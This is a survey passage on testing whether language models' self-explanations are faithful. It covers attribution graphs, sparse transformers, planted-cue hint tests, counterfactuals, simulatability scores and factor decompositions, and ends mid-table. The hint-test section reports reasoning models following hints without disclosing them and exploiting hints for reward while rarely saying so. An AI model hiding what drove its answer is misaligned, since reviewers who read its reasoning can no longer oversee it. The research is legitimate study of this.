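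Several groups are trying to automate this step. *ADAG* (2026) groups neurons by their patterns of attribution, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to related prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, took a simpler approach and asked GPT-5 mini to sort the features based on their descriptions. This cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with 585 features.

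They used it to repeat the Dallas experiment in Gemma-2-2B on 100 prompts about US states and foreign countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but the pipeline missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling its activity raised it, even on prompts that the model had got wrong. This is much better evidence for two-step recall than a single graph, although it comes from a small model and very similar questions.

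On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored at least as well as the human ones. But the scores came from a language model working from feature descriptions, which probably favours groups that a language model made from such descriptions. The pipeline also doesn't use the features' positions in the network or the connections between them. On arithmetic, where precise distinctions matter, its labels were too coarse to capture the known mechanism.

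Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, a task that would have taken a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours at the usual rate. Another model picked out ten for people to inspect, and two were interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma went on to name the Flathead River.

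The evidence on rhyming is less settled. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that the Haiku result rests on a few examples from a closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it. They replaced the transcoder with ordinary steering and tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, they added the difference-in-means vector for the two endings at a single token at the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. In Gemma 2 9B, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", altering words well before the rhyme.

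In another test, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written without steering, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the models fill in the ending. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been leading up to that rhyme. They conclude that planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

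*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoder circuits to study Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights and reached a different conclusion. The larger models did little planning at the start of the second line. Features for the end of a line became active only near the end of the second line, where they directed attention back to the first line for the rhyme. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as planning. Steering the end of the first line would change the rhyme whether the model uses that information throughout the second line or looks it up just before the rhyme. The fill-in test requires only that some of the words before the rhyme fit it. The Gemma example is harder to explain as a late lookup, but a steered model may use the information earlier than it normally would.

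### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to reduce the labour is to train models whose circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and removing only the circuit severely damaged it, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

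One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP computes one value that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model outputs. Unlike an attribution graph, the circuit explains why the attention head attends to that position.

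Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability that they hadn't traced.

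Even in these models, the researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they worked through by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be interpreted on their own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into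 the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second attempt, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

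## Behavioural tests of self-explanations

People with only text access to a model can't trace its circuits, but they can ask it to explain an answer and check the explanation against its answers to other questions.

### Reasons before and after the answer

A model can explain an answer after giving it (a post-hoc explanation) or write out its reasoning first, as in chain-of-thought prompting. Only reasoning written first can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the input from which the network computes that answer.

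How much a model's written reasoning affects its answer depends on the task. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a model with 175 billion weights answer before it had finished reasoning. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

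They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning. In one problem, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two numbers and correctly answered 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the error, calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, 4.67%.

On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could do more without it. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can be faithful even if it has no effect on the answer, though there is then no strong reason to expect it to be.

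The most familiar form of self-explanation is a free-text reason, such as "the patient's blood pressure is high". A model can also list the input words that mattered most, and researchers can test the list by erasing those words. In a self-generated counterfactual, the model describes a change that would have led to a different answer, such as "I would have predicted low risk if the blood pressure had been 110." This predicts the model's own behaviour, so anyone can test it by submitting the changed case.

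### Planted-cue tests

Free-text reasons are harder to test, because the researcher needs to know at least one real cause of the answer. In a planted-cue test, the researcher supplies the cause. They ask a question normally, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switches where the reasoning mentions the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint on 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

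The Rooney question came from an early test of this kind, *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023), by Miles Turpin, Bowman and others. They arranged for the earlier answers to be A, and also tried suggesting an answer in the prompt. The models followed such cues without mentioning them, according to the review of earlier work in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Those models came before reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Training that rewarded correct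 outcomes raised disclosure modestly, and then the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning disclosed the hint. The table covers the five hints that added text to the prompt.

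| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

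The overall rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

These higher rates don't show that reasoning models became more open between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. Young thinks the difference is probably due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as disclosure. The measured rate also depends on the judge. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%, while a keyword search combined with a panel of three other models gave 97.3%.

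Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, in which case the model had no influence to disclose. The sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and there were still 186 switches. If about as many answers would change by chance under any hint, chance would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row.

Disclosure also depends on which text people can see, and those who read only the final replies will miss most of it. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes the gap as suppression, though a reply to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include much reasoning.

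### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that planted-cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Every short explanation leaves something out, so one can omit the cue and still describe other things that influenced the answer.

One experiment took reasoning that, according to a judge, didn't mention the hint, and replaced it with three dots. If the model didn't rely on the reasoning, its answer would stay the same. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting.

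They also sampled many responses to the same hinted question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from a small Gemma model mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But if each response independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, and a user who saw a single response would find no mention of it 87% of the time. For two other small models, the chance across 16 responses stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped with less conspicuous hints.

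Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, given question $x$ and reasoning $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning the model writes when it sees the hint. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

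Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint or the new reasoning. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Swapping in only the new reasoning raises it to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three of their small models on every task, so the reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

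Their judge was poor at spotting disclosures. Only 36% of the texts it flagged disclosed the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the texts that did. They repeated two tests on texts with no hint words: the three-dots test and one that makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. Their conclusions held in both.

The mediation results show that the written reasoning helps cause the answer, but not that it explains the answer well. Suppose a hint points to B, and the model invents an argument for B and answers B because of that argument. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader would think that the evidence favoured B and couldn't know that a hint for C would have produced an argument for C. When a model omits the hint, its stated reasons may still have influenced the answer, but the omission is a serious problem for safety reviewers who read reasoning text to find improper influences.

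### Self-generated counterfactuals

Counterfactuals don't need a planted cause. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A model predicts a high risk of heart disease, and his doctor asks what would have to be different for it to predict low risk. Suppose that submitting the case again at every blood pressure shows that the prediction changes to low risk at 124. The model might offer any of these answers:

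| Blood pressure in the model's counterfactual | Prediction when resubmitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Low risk | Valid, but 14 points lower than necessary |
| 130 | High risk | A small change, but invalid |
| 124 | Low risk | Valid and minimal |

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the prediction, and minimal if no smaller change would do so. The first answer is true but not very informative, since it only places the boundary somewhere between 110 and 135. The second is worse, because the patient might work towards 130 believing that the model would then rate him low risk.

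To find the real boundaries, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, each containing every combination of values for two to four features. They had seven models make a prediction for every case, so they knew which changes would alter each prediction. They then asked the models for counterfactuals and tested these in a new conversation, so the original prediction couldn't influence the result.

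When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid counterfactual, but on the heart disease data its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the dataset's span. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest possible house, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction, and average validity on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. Under either instruction, no model found a minimal counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

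A counterfactual can be both valid and minimal, as the answer of 124 shows, but the two goals conflict when a model can't identify its own decision boundary. A large change is then more likely to be valid than a small one. Unstable predictions weren't the main cause of invalid counterfactuals. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the model's invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording.

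They found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of size in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion weights. Each model classified a film review or judged whether one sentence follows from another, then edited the text to reverse its own answer. Each doubling in size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points, or about 72 points between 1 billion and 64 billion weights.

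The two results are compatible. All the open models in the 2025 study had at least 27 billion weights, so the study didn't include the small models that do worst. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text an edit preserved, but didn't look for the smallest edit that would have worked. A large model could succeed in nearly every case by making a review more positive than necessary.

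Kalyvas and colleagues also compared prompts. One asked the model to name the main reason for its answer and then edit that part of the text. The resulting edits were smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they reversed the model's answer less often. The prompt made the explanations more convincing but less faithful, so judging them by their resemblance to human explanations would have favoured the worse prompt. This probably happened because the prompt directed the model to the words a person would choose, whether or not its answer depended on them.

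### Normalized Simulatability Gain

A counterfactual tests one change, which the model itself chooses. A simulatability test asks more generally whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used other language models as the observers. Each observer saw a question, the tested model's answer and a similar question. It predicted the model's answer to the similar question twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

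$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

where each Acc is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, and NSG is 33%. A score of 100% means that explanations make prediction perfect, zero means that they don't help, and a negative score means that they mislead. Without the denominator, explanations for a very predictable model would look poor simply because they had little error to remove.

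The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The researchers matched each question with a real case that differed in one or two features, giving 7,000 pairs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five observers. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. They helped most on diabetes (42.8%) and least on moral dilemmas (6.0%).

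NSG is an average, and some explanations misled the observers. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The victims' sex evidently affected its choice, but the explanation didn't mention it.

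Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an ideal observer that always named the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The explanations reached 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Evidence for privileged access

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

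| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than the other model's, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. But the advantage is small. The other model's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the value of self-explanations in this test doesn't depend on self-knowledge.

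The advantage could also come from something other than introspection. Some of it may come from reasoning text that the model wrote before answering and the outsider didn't see, though this can't explain the result for the Gemma models, which aren't reasoning models. But a model that tends to weigh cholesterol heavily will probably mention cholesterol when it explains one case and weigh it heavily in the next. The explanation fits the later answer because the same tendency produced both, even if the model has no access to how it computed the first answer. Experiments such as concept injection, in which researchers know the internal state that a report should match, can separate these possibilities better.

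### Human observers

All the observers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from considering the same question a second time, and no group did this without an explanation, so the two effects can't be separated. Still, a large rise in confidence with hardly any rise in accuracy is a bad sign for explanations that people use to decide how much to trust a model.

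The participants' written comments suggest that explanations help when they state a rule that people can apply directly to the new question. Without such a rule, a persuasive detail could mislead them. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

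Language models gained far more from the same kinds of explanation, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. Part of that gain may have come from the judges being more willing to guess when given explanations. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations, below chance, which suggests that it often declined to answer. The judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. A high NSG with language models as observers is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

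Hong and Roth also compared step-by-step reasoning with post-hoc explanations, which did slightly better on average in their tests with language-model judges. Reasoning that comes before an answer can influence that answer without necessarily being a better guide to the model's next one.

### The dispute over measurement

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in a July 2026 position paper that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Besides the objections about random answers and sensitivity to a stray comma, they warn that deleting words can make text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Text that a model has written or edited may also contain patterns that it favours, which would distort a test based on counterfactuals. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer.

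Some of these objections apply to planted-cue tests, since a model sensitive to small changes in a prompt may switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. They apply less to NSG, because Mayne, Kang and colleagues used real cases instead of damaged or model-written text and estimated how much of the error came from randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention simulatability only in a footnote and set it aside because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

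They propose judging self-explanations mainly by whether people make better decisions with them, for example when a doctor assesses a self-explanation as an argument on its merits. This works when the doctor can check the argument independently. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If so, measuring usefulness doesn't remove the need for a test of faithfulness, and their objections leave few such tests.

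NSG avoids many of the problems partly because it measures something different. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's debts are below 40% of income, or below 50% if the file contains a recommendation from the branch manager. It approves an applicant who has debts at 45% of income and a recommendation. The model's explanation is "I approved this application because debts are below half of income."

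This explanation gives the right rule for every applicant with a recommendation, so an observer can use it to predict that the model will approve such an applicant at 48% and reject one at 52%. If all the test cases include a recommendation, NSG will be 100%. But the model would have rejected the original application without the recommendation. A planted-cue test that added the recommendation would give a disclosure rate of zero, because the recommendation changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention it.

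Both scores would be correct. The explanation describes how the model treats similar applicants but omits a cause that an auditor would want to know. NSG would reveal the omission only if some test cases lacked a recommendation, because the observer would then wrongly predict approval at 45%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues used test cases that differed only in the features recorded in each dataset, so their study couldn't detect the influence of anything else in the prompt. Similarly, a planted-cue test can reveal only the influence of cues that the researcher thought to plant.

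## Splitting a prediction into stated factors

The loan explanation in the last example gave a reason but no numbers. A reader couldn't tell how much the debts counted, let alone the missing recommendation. Prediction decomposition tries to put a number on each factor. Working only with text, the researcher changes something in the prompt many times and estimates from the answers how far each factor raises or lowers the prediction. (Sparse autoencoders also split something into parts, but they split activations, not predictions.)

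### From input words to factors

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) can split a prediction into contributions from each word of the input. In LIME, the researcher deletes random words from a text, records the model's prediction for each altered copy, and fits a linear model with a coefficient for each word. If copies of a film review that keep the word "dull" score 0.2 lower than copies without it, other things being equal, "dull" gets a coefficient of −0.2. SHAP gives each word a Shapley value, which comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. According to *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026), Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee designed SHAP to unify LIME's approach and Shapley values.

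Single words are awkward units for explaining a language model. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a reason such as "the applicant's income is unstable" may depend on several sentences without depending on any one word. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies Shapley values to a model's answers, notes that text is hard to divide into separate variables. Newer methods therefore use factors described in ordinary language.

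### LAMP

Chen, Ko and colleagues (*LAMP*, 2026) take the factors from the model's own explanation. They ask the model for a probability, such as the probability that a film review is positive, along with five factors and a weight for each factor's importance. They make this request ten times, then use another prompt to merge the resulting 50 factors, many of them duplicates, into five. The model then weights these five.

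Next, they multiply each weight by a random number close to 1 and send the review, the factors and the changed weights back to the model, which gives a new probability. Their analogy is a home buyer with 50 clones, each of whom cares slightly more or less about the price or the local schools. After 50 rounds, they fit

$$p = \beta^\top w + \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the probability, $w$ lists the weights, $\beta$ lists the coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the linear fit misses.

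Suppose the model gives a review a 0.60 probability of being positive, with a weight of 0.5 for good acting and 0.4 for a slow plot. When the researcher raises the acting weight to 0.55, the probability rises to 0.68. When they instead raise the plot weight to 0.44, the probability falls to 0.58. The coefficients are 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 for acting and −0.02/0.04 = −0.5 for the plot. At the original weights, acting contributes 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the plot contributes −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, which add up to 0.60.

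The researcher has to decide how far to move the weights. If the changes are tiny, random variation in the model's answers swamps their effect. If they are large, the true relationship may curve and a straight line will fit it badly. For changes of up to $r$ in either direction, Chen and colleagues estimate the error as

$$\frac{c^2 r^4}{36} + \frac{s^2}{n\,r^{k}},$$

where $c$ measures the curvature, $s^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ is the number of answers and $k$ is the number of factors. The first term grows with $r$ and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

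$$r_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{9\,k\,s^2}{n\,c^2}\right)^{1/(k+4)}.$$

With five factors the exponent is 1/9, so doubling the curvature shrinks the best radius by only 14%. Chen and colleagues estimate the curvature by fitting a quadratic model to the answers, then discard any changes larger than $r_{\text{best}}$. The formula is only a guide, because they borrowed its second term from a simpler kind of regression, but discarding the large changes improved the fit for every model and dataset they tested.

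The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's probabilities that the line accounts for. The datasets contain film reviews, hateful text, and prompts that look harmful but may not be.

| Model | Film reviews | Possibly harmful prompts | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
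| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The line thus leaves 58% to 84% of the variation unexplained. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to cases where the model is nearly certain, because changing the weights then hardly moves the answer and leaves little variation to explain. R² was indeed higher for every model and dataset when the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8, but it never exceeded 0.59. They also tested whether a straight line was the wrong shape and found no sign of this in 466 of 529 fits, but with so few answers per fit, that is weak evidence that the line is right.

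### Rewritten texts and physicians' judgements

In slides for the AISTATS conference, Chen and colleagues worry that the linear fit might work only for artificial changes to the weights. To check this, they had a language model rewrite each text to put more or less emphasis on particular factors. In one film review, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". The tested model then gave a probability and new weights for the rewritten text, and the researchers used the old coefficients to predict that probability from the new weights.

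The mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, which corresponds to typical misses of about 7 to 28 percentage points. This was much better than always answering 0.5. LIME did worse than always answering 0.5 in 8 of 12 settings, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It had to fit a coefficient for every word using only 50 answers, so for any text with more than 50 different words, many sets of coefficients would fit equally well. SHAP had slightly lower errors than LAMP in two settings.

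The rewriting test is also easier to pass than it looks, because the tested model supplied both the new weights and the new probability. An accurate prediction shows that the two are consistent, but not that the weights describe what produced the probability. Many rewrites also stay close to the original, so repeating the model's first answer might have predicted the new one well. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate that would have been.

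They also had three gastroenterologists judge the factors in 13 published patient cases, to test whether each coefficient pointed in the direction a physician would expect. Average agreement with the physicians was 0.697 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.645 for Claude, 0.624 for Gemini and 0.461 for Mistral, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.635. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs are at least as factually valid as the physicians' own judgements. That seems too strong for 13 cases and a lead of 0.01 for Claude and 0.06 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the physicians only judged whether a factor counted for or against a diagnosis, random guesses would match theirs about half the time. Agreement with experts also tests whether the factors are plausible rather than whether they are faithful to the model.

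### Weights in the prompt

Chen and colleagues describe LAMP as a test of consistency and say they don't aim to establish whether the factors are causally correct. They write that the linear model shows which reported "dials" the language model responds to, but shouldn't be used to explain the underlying mechanism.

This caution is necessary because the changed weights are part of the prompt. When a prompt gives "good acting" an importance of 0.55 instead of 0.5, a model that follows instructions may raise its probability for that reason alone, even if acting played no part in its first answer. LAMP therefore shows that the model responds to stated weights in a fairly regular way, but not which factors the model used before anyone stated them.

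A useful control would give the model five factors it had never cited and vary their weights instead. If the probabilities followed those weights just as well, the coefficients would mostly measure how the model follows a prompt. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard by comparing the weights models report with weights that researchers had trained into them, and the correlations were about 0.5.

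LAMP also can't find a factor that the model doesn't state. In the Rooney question, it would have assigned coefficients to the model's stated reasons about sport but not to the run of A's.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring how much a model relies on the facts in its input, regardless of how its output describes them. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measures this reliance in a simulated ranking task where the researchers know how much each field should count. The four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, relied too much on group-linked fields that predicted nothing and adjusted too little when those fields became predictive.

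### Shapley values and PRISM

PRISM, the method in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), also varies the facts. It prompts a model for a probability with and without each fact, then uses Shapley values to divide the total effect among the facts.

They work in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because these can take any value, whereas contributions added directly to a probability could push it above 1. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease from two facts, A and B:

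| Facts in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0.27 |
| A only | 0 | 0.50 |
| B only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.73 |

The effect of A depends on whether the model already has B. Adding A first raises the log-odds from −1 to 0, a gain of 1. Adding it after B raises them from −0.5 to 1, a gain of 1.5. A's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 1.25. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.75. Adding both values to the starting log-odds gives −1 + 1.25 + 0.75 = 1, or a probability of about 0.73.

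For $m$ facts, the contribution of fact $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other facts and $v$ is the log-odds that the model gives for a set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$. Ten facts have 1,024 possible subsets, so PRISM samples random orders instead of trying them all.

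For each sample, the model estimates two probabilities in the same prompt, one with the fact and one without it. Nan and colleagues pair the estimates because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing two cases than at giving an exact probability. They average the differences for each fact, add the averages to a base rate and convert the total back into a probability.

For tabular data, they found that marking a missing fact as "unknown" could itself raise the model's risk estimate, so they fill the gaps with the values of a reference person. For stroke, this is a 40-year-old man with no hypertension or heart disease. For one 82-year-old woman in the data, the contributions were 1.64 for hypertension, 1.17 for age, 0.85 for smoking, 0.66 for heart disease and −0.08 for being female. With a base rate of 1%, these give a 41% risk of stroke.

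That percentage depends heavily on the base rate. When Nan and colleagues asked a language model for the reference person's risk, the average answer was 0.1%. With that base rate, the same contributions would give a risk of 6.5%. The base rate matters to anyone who reads the result as a probability, but it doesn't affect how PRISM ranks patients, because they all share it.

Individual contributions can look odd too. An average glucose level of 117 added 0.98 to the log-odds for a 29-year-old, while a level of 224 added only 0.62 for a 68-year-old with heart disease. The patients' other facts may explain the difference, or the estimates may be very noisy because they use only ten samples per fact.

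Nan and colleagues tested PRISM on 300 cases from each of four datasets. The table gives the AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5. "Direct" is the average of ten ordinary answers from the same model.

| Prediction | GPT-4.1-mini, direct | GPT-4.1-mini, PRISM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.816 | 0.851 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| Heart disease | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
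| Stroke | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.826 |
| Loan default | 0.636 | 0.655 | 0.528 | 0.654 |

PRISM was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, but its standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so only Gemini's improvement on loans is clearly larger than the noise. PRISM also uses far more estimates. For stroke, ten facts with ten paired comparisons each require 200 estimates, and each patient took 93 seconds on average.

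PRISM can also handle ordinary text. A language model first proposes a set of separate aspects and summarises what the text contains about each. These summaries serve as the facts, so PRISM can't assign a contribution to anything they omit. Nan and colleagues used eight aspects of hospital discharge notes to predict which of 200 patients would return within 30 days. PRISM's AUROC was slightly lower than that of the average of five direct answers (0.630 against 0.641 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 0.659 against 0.672 for Gemini).

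### Explaining a prediction or replacing it

For one of those patients, who did return to hospital, direct prompting gave a probability of 0.35 and PRISM gave 0.79. PRISM's contributions explain how it reached 0.79, but they can't explain why the model answered 0.35 when prompted directly.

For an ordinary statistical model, Shapley values always add up to the model's prediction. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't apply to probabilities that a language model writes as text. The model's answers vary, and its direct answer isn't used in the reconstruction. PRISM therefore produces a new prediction by a more readable procedure. That may be an improvement, particularly when the new prediction is more accurate, but accuracy doesn't show that the contributions faithfully explain the model's direct answer.

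An earlier method, question decomposition, also changed how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues had a model split a question into simpler ones. (The first author is Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic, not the Radhakrishnan of the steering studies.) For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed. In the strictest version, factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question. It then uses those answers to answer the original.

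| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
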